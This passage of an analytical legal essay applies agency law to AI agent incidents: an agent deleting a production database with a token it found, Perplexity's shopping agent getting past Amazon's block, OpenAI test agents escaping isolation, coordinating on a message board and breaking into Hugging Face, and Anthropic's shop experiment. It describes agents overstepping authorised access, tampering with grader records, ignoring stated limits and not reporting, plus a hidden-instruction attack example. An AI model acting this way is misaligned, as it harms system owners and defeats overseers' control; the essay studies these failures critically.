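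The version without the instruction is closer to PocketOS, since a model might treat the script as an obstacle to finishing the problems, while the version with it is closer to Replit. The express instruction clearly helped but did not always work. These are old models in an artificial setting, and 100 runs give only a rough rate (seven sabotaged runs are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 14%). Even so, a 1% failure rate would be alarming for an AI agent that does hundreds of tasks a week with access to a live database.

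Crane, drawing on his own loss, similarly argues that a provider's instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing", and that enforcement has to come from the systems the AI agent connects to. The law of agency can rely on instructions because a human agent usually understands them and has reasons to follow them, including keeping her job and avoiding a lawsuit. Because software may disregard an instruction, it also needs limits that work even when it does.

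### Least privilege

The oldest such limit in computer security is the principle of least privilege. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote in a 1975 paper on protecting information in computer systems that every program and every user should have only the access needed to complete the job. With a token that could only add and remove domains, the AI agent could not have deleted a volume, whether it misread a rule, ignored it or guessed.

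Least privilege makes the deletion fail when the engineer attempts it. A legal standard of reasonableness cannot stop the deletion, because a court applies it afterwards to decide whether she should have known better. It may give the company a claim against her.

Railway's existing tokens would have solved only part of the problem. A token for PocketOS's staging environment could not have affected the production volume. But PocketOS needed its token to manage domains, and the domains that customers use presumably belong to production. Abdelwahab says Railway's ordinary tokens can restrict access to a project and environment, but he mentions no restriction on the type of action. He does mention more detailed permissions for outside applications that a user connects to Railway. PocketOS might therefore have chosen the narrowest token available for managing its domains and still let the AI agent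 delete the database. Crane's demand that companies be able to limit a token by operation, as well as by environment and resource, fits the facts better than Railway's reply.

Least privilege also has to cover everything the AI agent can reach, because restricting one token achieves very little if an unrestricted one is on the same machine. The credential that PocketOS meant the AI agent to use in staging may have been suitably narrow, but when it didn't work, the AI agent found a broader one in another file. Narrow permissions can even make this more likely, because more tasks stall for lack of access.

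Least privilege also requires someone to decide in advance what access the job needs. That difficulty also leads principals to give human agents discretion. The work stops if the company grants too little access, and the AI agent can do harm if it grants too much. Even if PocketOS had restricted the token to domains, the agent could have used it to remove the live site's address and take the site offline. Whether a particular removal was proper would still depend on what PocketOS had asked for, so least privilege leaves fewer cases to be decided by implied authority but doesn't replace it.

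### The confused deputy

A program may also have exactly the access it needs and misuse it for someone who lacks that access. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 article by the programmer Norm Hardy. His example was a compiler, a program that turns code into something a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write in a protected directory because it recorded usage statistics there. Users could tell it where to save some of its output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

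The user had no permission to change the billing file, but the compiler did, for its own record-keeping. It could not keep that permission separate from the user's request. Stricter limits would not easily have helped, because the compiler needed to write in that directory. The remedy is for the program to carry out each request with the permissions of the person who made it. The compiler would then have tried to open the billing file as the user, and the system would have blocked it.

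AI agents are very vulnerable to this problem because they receive instructions and information in the same text. Suppose a company gives an agent access to its email and files so that the agent can answer customers. A stranger sends a message with a hidden instruction to attach a confidential contract to the reply. The agent has permission to read the contract and to send email from the company's account. The stranger has neither permission, but gets the contract if the agent follows the instruction.

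A human assistant might email a confidential contract to an outsider who forged a request from her manager. If the forgery was convincing enough, she acted reasonably and her employer may have no claim against her, but the outsider still has the contract. A system that refused to send confidential files at an outsider's request would have prevented the loss however convincing the message was.

The PocketOS deletion partly resembles a confused deputy problem, because the AI agent used a token that PocketOS had created for managing domains to carry out a staging task. It is not a standard case, since nobody tricked the agent. If each task had come with its own credentials and the agent could use no others, the token it found in an unrelated file would have been useless to it.

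Railway's newer connection for AI tools partly does this. The user approves access in a browser and chooses which projects to include, and the connection uses short-lived tokens that it does not store on the user's disk. But if one of the connection's tools can delete something, an AI agent can still use it on the wrong thing within a project that the user has approved. Abdelwahab's claim that an agent cannot "go rogue" because the connection offers only a fixed set of tools is therefore too strong.

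Crane would also require a confirmation for every destructive command that an AI agent cannot complete by itself. His first suggestion, typing the name of the volume, would not meet that standard, because an AI agent can type the name too. A text message to a human would work better, if the AI agent cannot read that person's messages. Railway has since extended its 48-hour delay to deletions through the API. If the delay had been in place that Friday afternoon, Crane would have had until Sunday afternoon to undo the deletion himself.

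## Amazon v. Perplexity and permission to enter another company's system

PocketOS owned the database that its AI agent deleted, so the dispute over authority depended on what PocketOS wanted. But much of the work people give to AI agents takes place on someone else's computers. In *Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI*, shoppers wanted an AI agent to use their Amazon accounts, and Amazon objected. Two federal courts have reached opposite results on this arrangement.

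### Amazon's objection

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, which runs on the user's own machine. Comet's optional AI agent, which the courts call the Assistant, can search a shopping site and place orders from the user's account.

The dispute began before Comet was released. Kaba (2025), writing as Amazon's lawyer in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, says that in November 2024 Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts it managed. Amazon complained, and Perplexity agreed to keep AI agents out of the store until the two companies settled on terms. In August 2025, Amazon noticed the Assistant on its site. Comet was identifying itself as Chrome, and Perplexity refused to change this. Amazon then blocked the Assistant, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around the block.

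A demand letter is one side's account, but both sides agree that the refusal happened. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the appeal court considered Perplexity's decision not to use a "user-agent string" central to the dispute. This short piece of text identifies the software requesting a web page. A string that named the Assistant would have let Amazon block it.

Kaba's letter gives two main reasons for wanting that control. The Assistant might miss the best price or delivery option, and attackers might hijack it to steal customers' data. The first concern is about the Assistant's loyalty to the user. Perplexity suspected that Amazon wanted to protect its advertising, and both explanations could be true. The Indian Express quotes Perplexity's complaint that AI agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on Amazon.

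Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. The CFAA applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization", or exceeds authorised access, and obtains information by doing so. It is a criminal statute, but a victim can also sue if its losses reach $5,000 within a year.

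### The injunction of March 2026

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026) reports that the order barred Comet's AI agents from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Courthouse News).

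She relied on the Ninth Circuit's *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), which lawyers usually call *Power Ventures* after the company Vachani ran. Power's website gathered a person's contacts from several social networks on one page. In December 2008 it offered $100 to each of the first 100 people who brought in 100 new friends, and it used consenting users' Facebook accounts to spread the offer. Facebook told Power to stop and blocked its IP address, but Power switched addresses and continued.

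The court held that Power broke the CFAA by continuing after it received Facebook's letter. The users' consent was not enough, because Power also needed Facebook's permission. *Facebook, Inc. v. Power Ventures, Inc* (2016), a post on a trade-secrets law blog, recounts the court's analogy of a person who wants to borrow a friend's jewellery from a safe deposit box. The friend agrees, but the bank bars the borrower when he arrives with a shotgun, so he now needs the bank's permission as well as his friend's.

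Perplexity's conduct looks much like Power's, since both companies had willing users, were clearly refused by the platform, and got around its block. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had previously applied *Power Ventures* to AI agents.

The injunction never took effect. Chesney delayed it for a week, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, then suspended it while considering Perplexity's appeal (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

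### Who accesses the site

The appeal depended on how Comet works. When a user asks the Assistant to buy batteries, for example, it takes a screenshot of her browser and sends it to Perplexity's servers. The servers determine the next step, such as typing "AA batteries" into the search box, and send back an instruction. Her browser then carries out the step, contacting Amazon from her own computer. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's.

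On 4 August 2026, a three-judge panel vacated the injunction because Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed its computers at all. The panel followed *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court described "access" as entering a computer system or part of one. The CFAA punishes "whoever" does this without authorisation, and "whoever" means a person or an organisation. The panel held that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

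That left the user and Perplexity. The panel held that Perplexity did not enter Amazon's servers merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. The user had entered them, with the Assistant's help. *Power Ventures* did not require a different result, because the court in that case had assumed without discussion that Power accessed Facebook and had mostly analyzed whether Power had permission.

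The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity were accessing Amazon's systems illegally, its users might be criminally liable for helping. The judges doubted that Congress meant to expose people to prosecution for shopping with an AI browser.

At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, according to a news report carried by Stockopedia. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy", he added. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card details at the checkout. But Safari's user still chooses what to buy, whereas the Assistant can choose products on instructions from Perplexity's servers. That makes it harder to argue that only the user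 enters Amazon's computers.

Still, the panel's answer fits the federal statute reasonably well. The user set the task, and her computer contacted Amazon using her account. The answer is less convincing under the California statute, which also covers someone who causes a computer to be accessed. Perplexity's instructions arguably cause many of the browser's requests. The panel acknowledged that California's definition of access might be broader, but held that the question was still who accessed the computer or caused the access, and that this was the user.

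Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the panel's ruling (Konnath, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The panel's ruling, which sent the case back to the district court, therefore stands. It concerns a preliminary injunction, so Amazon could still try to prove its claims on fuller evidence.

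### Two permissions

The Ninth Circuit interpreted two computer-access statutes and did not rule on agency law. It called the Assistant a tool when explaining whom the word "whoever" referred to, citing a statutory definition and a dictionary. McCarthy had complained in an earlier post, *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, that Chesney ignored the case's most novel feature, which was that the AI agent acted on the user's behalf.

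Agency law could have established what the user wanted done, but that would have settled only half of the question, because a principal cannot give an agent rights that the principal lacks. Suppose the company from the laptop example sends its buyer to a wholesaler's private warehouse. The company decides what she may buy on its behalf, but she needs the wholesaler's permission to enter. If the wholesaler bars her, her employer's instruction to go in anyway gives her no right to be there. Her duty under § 8.09 of the Restatement to follow instructions does not excuse her, since it covers only lawful instructions.

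An AI agent that uses someone else's system needs both its principal's authority and the owner's permission. If a user asks for batteries and the Assistant orders a television, it has exceeded her authority, even if Amazon allows the purchase. If she sends it into an account that Amazon has closed, it has her authority but not Amazon's permission. Authority and permission are easy to confuse in a case like PocketOS, where the company that gave the instructions also owned the data.

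Comet's users fall between those examples. They had valid accounts, and Amazon objected only to the software they used. The panel did not have to answer the hard question of whether permission to hold an account includes permission for account holders to send someone or something else in their place.

Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, argues that a user's permission should usually be enough to authorize an AI agent to use her account. He quotes the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who says a website that grants an account "confers rights on the account holder and her agents", though the agents' rights extend only to acting for her. Wu also relies on *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018). Rimini, a software-support company, downloaded Oracle's materials for customers who had licences to them, using automated tools that Oracle's terms prohibited. The Ninth Circuit held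 that this did not violate the California statute, because the customers were entitled to the materials and Rimini had only used a forbidden method to get them.

Wu therefore proposes that courts presume a provider shares its user's permission as long as its AI agent is doing what she asked. The provider would lose that protection if it used her session for its own ends. Under his test, Perplexity could send screenshots to its servers in order to buy the batteries, but it would need Amazon's permission before using her login to collect Amazon's prices for its own database. The test is close to the Restatement's test for implied authority.

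The test works well for the user's side, but *Power Ventures* is a serious obstacle on Amazon's side. A shop that welcomes a customer may still turn away the assistant she sends, and Amazon refused Perplexity about as plainly as Facebook refused Power. Wu replies that Amazon's block targeted the user's choice of software and left her login valid, so it limited only how she used access she was entitled to. He concedes that the Supreme Court in *Van Buren* left open whether the CFAA covers only technical barriers or also limits set by contracts and policies.

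Wu's better argument is that an anti-hacking law is the wrong law for this dispute. If a company could make using any unwelcome software a federal offence by sending a letter, it would have a great deal of power over what its customers use. But this argument concerns how the law should enforce the owner's refusal, not whether the user can overrule it.

### What the panel left open

The panel said it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Because it addressed only the question of access, it did not decide whether Amazon's refusal withdrew authorisation, as ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes.

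It also did not rule out contract claims. A footnote says that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Those terms require AI agents to identify themselves and restrict them to the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026). But IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* says the terms address customers who use or enable an AI agent, and suggests that the customers, if anyone, are breaking them. Amazon may close such customers' accounts, but Wu found nothing in the record to suggest that it had done this to anyone using the Assistant, perhaps because it would lose shoppers.

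A company that has itself accepted a website's terms can face serious contract claims. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) describes LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ Labs, which collected data from public profiles. hiQ won an important CFAA ruling in the Ninth Circuit in 2022, but the district court later found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ. Amazon would have to show that Perplexity had agreed to its terms, or find another legal theory. The panel also left tort claims open, and Ropes & Gray mention trespass to chattels, which protects movable property such as servers from interference.

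The result might also differ for an AI agent that runs on its provider's servers. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, works on its own virtual computer, so a website receives its requests from the provider's equipment. The panel left open whether Perplexity might, on other facts, control the Assistant in a way that amounted to entering Amazon's servers. Wu considers the location of the software a poor basis for a lasting rule, and relying on it produces odd results. A user who requests batteries through an agent on their own computer would be the one entering Amazon's site, but perhaps not if they typed the same request into an agent that runs on its provider's servers.

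A provider could also design its software to take advantage of the distinction. Ropes & Gray advises developers that a design is less likely to raise CFAA concerns if the user's device contacts the other company's system. Such a design does not show that the system's owner has agreed to the access. Perplexity's 2024 purchases are harder to defend on the panel's reasoning, because Perplexity managed the accounts itself and could not so easily say that only its customers had entered Amazon's system.

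In comments beneath McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman expects courts to look closely at how much a provider does to help its users. He writes that at some undefined point the provider becomes the one who legally acts. He also asks where the ruling leaves users. The panel wanted to spare them criminal liability as Perplexity's accomplices, but it did so by finding that they were the ones accessing Amazon. If Amazon withdrew a customer's own permission and she sent the Assistant in anyway, she would be the obvious defendant.

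The panel's reasoning depends on a user having asked for the access. If an AI agent with a shopping task logged into a site that its user had never mentioned, it would be hard to say that the user "intentionally" accessed it, as the CFAA requires. The agent's provider might not have intended the access either. Judge John Hinderaker asked at the June hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" If it does not, an agent could enter a system without its user's authority or the owner's permission, and the owner might have nobody to sue under the CFAA.

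## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and the duty to stay within the mandate

In July 2026, before the Ninth Circuit ruled for Perplexity in August, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents had neither OpenAI's authority nor Hugging Face's permission. No human directed the attack, and it was well outside the task OpenAI had set.

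### The test and the intrusion

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each AI agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. The agents found ways around both restrictions, and many then searched other companies' computers for help with the test.

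Two accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

Roughly 1,200 agents found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, according to METR, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained "limited private data". They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

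The agents were apparently trying to pass the test. Many of them had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed, because the stated weakness did not give access to the flag. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags by another route. But they had read about the test online, and expected a grader to reject any flag obtained the wrong way. METR concludes that they went into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so they could have passed days earlier by submitting the flags they had.

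OpenAI puts more weight on the search for ready-made solutions. The two motives are hard to separate, and most of the 100 agents METR studied from the hour when the most agents joined the attack showed both. Of these agents, 97 showed an interest in the grader, and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The exact counts may be off, because the transcripts were too long for people to get through and METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read them. METR could not rule out that the model had misled them.

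### Section 8.09 and the impossible task

If OpenAI had given the same assignment to a human security tester, section 8.09 of the Restatement would require her to act only within her actual authority. The agents' instructions in ExploitGym were to attack one program through one weakness, and included a warning that other methods would fail. A tester with those instructions could not reasonably believe that her employer wanted her to break into Hugging Face.

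The agents often generated text acknowledging this. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", one wrote in its chain of thought, the text a model produces before it acts. Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued on the grounds that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it too. METR searched at most a few dozen transcripts for such statements, so nobody knows how common they were, but it found no agent that concluded the attack was part of the task.

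The most interesting excuse is that the task was impossible. Implied authority, which decided the PocketOS case, covers steps necessary to the job, so a forbidden method may look necessary when every permitted one fails.

The laptop buyer shows why that argument doesn't work. Suppose no shop will sell her 20 laptops for under $8,000. She still cannot take them from a warehouse at night or spend $9,000, however much her employer needs them. By setting a limit, the company accepted that she might come back with nothing. Under § 2.02, an express limit on price or method is very good evidence of what the principal wants, and the agent's enthusiasm for the job does not change that limit.

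She should tell the company that the job can't be done, as § 8.11 requires. The agents did badly on this duty. A search of all the transcripts found none that alerted a human to what was going on, and between three and six that considered it. One reasoned that reporting some exposed credentials was not its task. Another noted that it had no user to notify. That would be a reasonable excuse if OpenAI had provided no way to report a problem, but METR adds that the agents never looked for one. OpenAI is now changing its training to reward models for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping.

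If OpenAI had ordered the human tester to break into Hugging Face, she could have refused without breaching any duty to her employer, because section 8.09 obliges her to follow only lawful instructions. If she had obeyed, Hugging Face could have sued her personally, because an agent is liable for the wrongs she commits even when her principal ordered them.

### Why the loyalty rules fit less well

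The rules against self-dealing apply when an agent uses her position for her own benefit or a third party's. They would clearly cover a tester who broke into Hugging Face to sell its data. Neither report describes an AI agent trying to make money or to keep anything for use after the test. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's earlier statement that the models acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem".

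There is still a case for calling the agents disloyal. OpenAI ran the test to learn what its models could do, and a false pass would have made the result useless. At least 20% of the agents in METR's dataset showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own work to fool the grader, and about 7% carried out small trial alterations. A human tester who falsified her records to get a better result would be putting her own interests ahead of her employer's.

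To reach that conclusion about software, however, a court would have to decide whether a high score benefits the AI agent that receives it. It would also have to decide for whose benefit an agent acts when it helps another copy of the same model. Several agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn something about the grader.

A court could apply the mandate rule without deciding any of this, by comparing what OpenAI had authorised with what the agents did. The attack would be a breach whether the agents were pursuing a score, helping one another or trying to advance OpenAI's research. That makes the mandate rule much easier to apply to software whose motives, if it has any, are unclear.

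### Agents that recruit agents

AI agents delegated much of the work at Hugging Face to other AI agents. Agency law has rules for such delegation. Under § 3.15 of the Restatement, a subagent is someone whom an agent appoints to do work that the agent agreed to do for the principal. The agent needs the principal's authority to appoint a subagent, is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does, and cannot give the subagent more authority than the agent has. If the laptop buyer is allowed to send a colleague to the shop, the colleague can spend up to $8,000 on laptops but nothing on chairs.

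One agent with an unusually large computing budget became a coordinator on the message board. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

None of these appointments was valid under § 3.15. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, so the coordinator had no authority to recruit anybody, even for the legitimate part of the test. It also had no authority over Hugging Face's systems to pass on. Having more agents does not change this. If 700 agents may each attack one test program, together they may attack at most 700 test programs, and they still may not attack Hugging Face. The agents could achieve more together, though, and METR thinks the group reached several milestones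 that no single agent of similar ability could have reached alone.

OpenAI describes one agent that was about to run code on Hugging Face's system. Its chain of thought included the statement that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and the agent paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent's next reasoning included "GO authorization arrived!", and the agent went ahead.

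Section 8.09 requires an agent to follow instructions from the principal and from "persons designated by the principal". OpenAI had not designated the agent that posted "GO", so its message carried no authority. A human employee could make the same mistake if a confident colleague told her everything was cleared, and she might have a defence if her employer had led her to think the colleague was in charge. The AI agents have a weak version of that defence, because OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to one another in some settings, and one researcher suggested to METR that this could explain their behaviour. But OpenAI had not switched on those features for this test, and the agents' excited reactions on finding the board suggest that they had not expected to encounter other agents.

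The agents developed some rules of their own. They could put a piece of work on hold or veto a proposal, and one proposal to email the owner of a private dataset was vetoed on ethical grounds. These rules sometimes made matters worse, because agents assumed that whatever the board had not prohibited was allowed. One agent that had obtained credentials for a cloud service noted that the board had not prohibited using them, and concluded that it was free to see what they gave access to.

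Some agents also began to sign their messages cryptographically after one of them accidentally posted under another's name. At least 19 agents published keys, and they had sent 429 signed messages by 13 July. A reader could check that an order came from a particular agent, but not that OpenAI had given that agent any authority to delegate. The signatures were therefore no better evidence of authority than the token in the PocketOS case.

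A draft bill that Senator Mark Warner released on 29 June 2026 would set federal rules for AI agents that act for consumers, according to DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026). It would ban handing authority to other agents unless the user specifically consents, according to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*. The ban resembles § 3.15 but is stricter, because a human agent's authority to appoint a subagent can be implied. It would help most with products designed to pass work to other software, and less with agents that find each other by accident.

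The agents at Hugging Face at least all had the same principal. If one company's AI agent took orders from another company's agent, the company whose agent gave the orders could say that it had never appointed the agent that carried them out, and the other company could say that it had never authorised the work. The victim would have to work out which company was responsible, possibly from records that the agents had altered.

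### When the principal has to pay

Hugging Face would care mainly about whether OpenAI has to compensate it, which is a separate legal question from whether the agents exceeded their authority. Employers are often liable for acts by their employees that they never authorised, and sometimes for acts they expressly prohibited.

In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), an English bus company had given its drivers printed cards telling them not to race or obstruct other companies' buses. One driver pulled in front of a rival's bus anyway and overturned it. The court held that the company could be liable despite the cards, because the driver was driving its bus and trying to win passengers for it.

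An employer is not liable when an employee abandons the job altogether. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), Baron Parke distinguished a servant who goes out of his way while on his master's business from one who is "on a frolic of his own". Under section 7.07 of the Restatement, which also covered the PocketOS engineer, the test is whether the employee still meant to serve some purpose of the employer.

A human tester's zeal would therefore help Hugging Face show that she was still doing OpenAI's work, though it would give her no defence if OpenAI accused her of exceeding her instructions. OpenAI could answer that the agents had left their assigned task, and one of them did generate the remark that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. But most were still trying to pass the test OpenAI had given them, and under § 7.07 it is enough that an employee acts partly to serve the employer.

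This argument is harder to make about software. An employer is liable under § 7.07 only if the employee committed a wrong, which usually requires intent or carelessness, and no court has settled whether an AI agent is capable of either. Section 7.05 is more direct because it makes a principal liable for its own negligence in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent. The court need only examine what people at the company did, so it can ask the same questions about their control of a program as about their control of an employee.

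The evidence on supervision is mixed, but much of it counts against OpenAI. An agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May, two months before the attack, and an internal team noticed the message board activity and the forbidden internet access later that month. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage in a shared service. OpenAI's security team rebuilt the service, which also erased the board, and the tests resumed. The leaders who handled the outage did not know what the board was or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded its alignment work, meant to make models behave as intended, had failed as much as its security.

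OpenAI also had programs that monitor models' chains of thought for misconduct, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved the monitors since July using what it learned from the incident. This makes the estimate less damaging, because a court would ask what a reasonable company would have done with the tools it had in early July.

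OpenAI's best defence is that it had tested the isolation of these agents, and that they escaped through flaws nobody knew about, which no company can fully guard against. But a court generally asks whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether the defendant predicted the exact route. After May, OpenAI had reason to think that agents under test would try to get out, so it would be expected to do more than fix the known flaws before testing them again.

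### Staying in scope as a test result

A company can put the same AI agent in the same situation hundreds of times and count how often it breaks its instructions, whereas an employer can usually judge whether an employee will follow instructions only from references and experience. Palisade's shutdown experiment made such a count, and OpenAI has since done something similar for conduct that goes beyond the assigned task.

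After the incident, OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model behind most of the attack. As the run went on, the model more often searched for hidden files, inspected network settings and probed the limits of its tools. The training reinforced this behaviour, which may have made the model more likely to try similar things in July. OpenAI did not have these findings when it started the tests.

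After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises surrounding systems while it works on ExploitGym. The rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and controls used in the public version of ChatGPT. The number of attacks that remain can't be calculated from that ratio alone. For example, if a model attacked other systems in 30% of runs without the controls, a hundredfold reduction would leave three attacks in every thousand runs, which would still be a lot for a product that millions of people use.

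Tests can also determine whether development goes ahead. In late August, OpenAI had its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller-scale training and tests to check how its models behaved and whether its safeguards worked.

Results like these could matter in a negligence case. A company that measured a high rate of out-of-scope attacks and released the model without adequate safeguards would struggle to argue that a later attack was unforeseeable.

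### Law-following AI

Under § 8.09, an agent has no duty to obey unlawful instructions, but agency law relies on the rest of the legal system, including possible imprisonment, to make a human agent refuse them. In *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that developers need to build this refusal into software. They say an AI agent in a high-stakes setting such as government should be loyal to its principal only within the law, and should be designed to comply with core parts of constitutional and criminal law even when its principal orders otherwise. They also propose that the law place duties directly on AI agents, which would be a considerable change, since only people and organisations currently have legal duties.

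Their main worry is a principal who uses an obedient machine to commit a crime. In July, nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face. The proposal would still cover the attack, because it would give an AI agent its own duty not to break into computers, whatever its instructions said or left out.

The obvious objection is that the law is often unclear. Whether a hacking command is lawful, for example, depends on who owns the computer and what the owner has permitted. The agents could lawfully hack the test program but not Hugging Face. Federal judges disagreed about whether Perplexity's shopping software had broken the law. An AI agent that refused whenever it was uncertain would be of little use to security researchers, but if it settled the doubtful cases itself, it would be deciding questions that belong to judges.

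O'Keefe and colleagues reply that current models can read and reason about ordinary legal language, and that their own concern is mostly with serious, well-established laws. This reply is reasonable for the Hugging Face case, since breaking into a stranger's servers with stolen credentials is not a borderline case. But the incident suggests that a lack of legal knowledge may not be the main problem, because some agents accurately stated the limit and then crossed it. Developers would have to train models to act on the limits they can already state, and then count how often the models still cross them.

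### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Congress is considering making the companies liable instead. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley called for new AI regulation. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes this position as at odds with much of his Republican party. The day after the hearing, he and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would create civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents, according to Graham (2026), *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.

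Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a victim may have nobody to sue when an AI agent breaks into a computer system on its own. The Perplexity case exposed this gap, and the Hawley-Murphy bill addresses it. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would extend the statute to operators who knowingly run an AI agent that "recklessly causes" damage or loss through hacking. Developers would be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that their agent could hack and they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop such hacking.

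The bill's provision on developers is close to negligent supervision under § 7.05, with criminal penalties added. OpenAI would have been both the developer and the operator in July. It was testing how well the agents could hack, so it could hardly have denied knowing that they were able to, and the argument would have been about whether its safeguards were reasonable. The Constitution bars retroactive criminal laws, so the bill could not lead to a prosecution over July's attack. The provision on operators is less clear. If it requires the AI agent itself to be reckless, a court would need to decide whether software can be reckless, a kind of question the bill would otherwise avoid.

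Hawley wants the law to treat AI agents as products. On that view, nobody needs to ask what authority an agent had, just as nobody asks this about a faulty brake. Businesses that buy these products may still end up paying. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) points out that one large provider's updated terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A contract can decide which company reimburses the other, but it cannot protect either from prosecution.

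On 9 November, Dickinson Wright still considered the bill's passage uncertain. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the incoming Democratic majorities will press for laws on AI safety and cybersecurity, but describes their scope and timing as uncertain under divided government. President Trump, who could veto the bill, has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI.

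## Anthropic's shop and the duty to account for money and goods

Anthropic gave an AI agent a small shop to run in its San Francisco office and published the results. Unlike OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, which misused access and computing power, this agent had been given a business to run. The shop is a good test of § 8.12 of the Restatement, which requires an agent to keep the principal's property separate, record what comes in and goes out, and report it.

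### A month of trading

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a post from June 2025, describes a shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, managed for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic ran the project with Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company whose staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee.

Claudius was told to make a profit by selling popular products from wholesalers, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The published instructions have a placeholder for the opening balance. Claudius could search the web, change prices, keep notes, and talk to customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. It also had an email tool for ordering stock, but the emails were not real and Andon Labs played the wholesaler.

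The shop lost money. An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted one too, and Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without looking up what they cost. The shop's net value fell most sharply when it bought a lot of these cubes to sell for less than it had paid. Customers also talked Claudius into giving them discount codes, and it gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off even though, as one of them pointed out, they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius announced an end to the discount codes but was offering them again within days.

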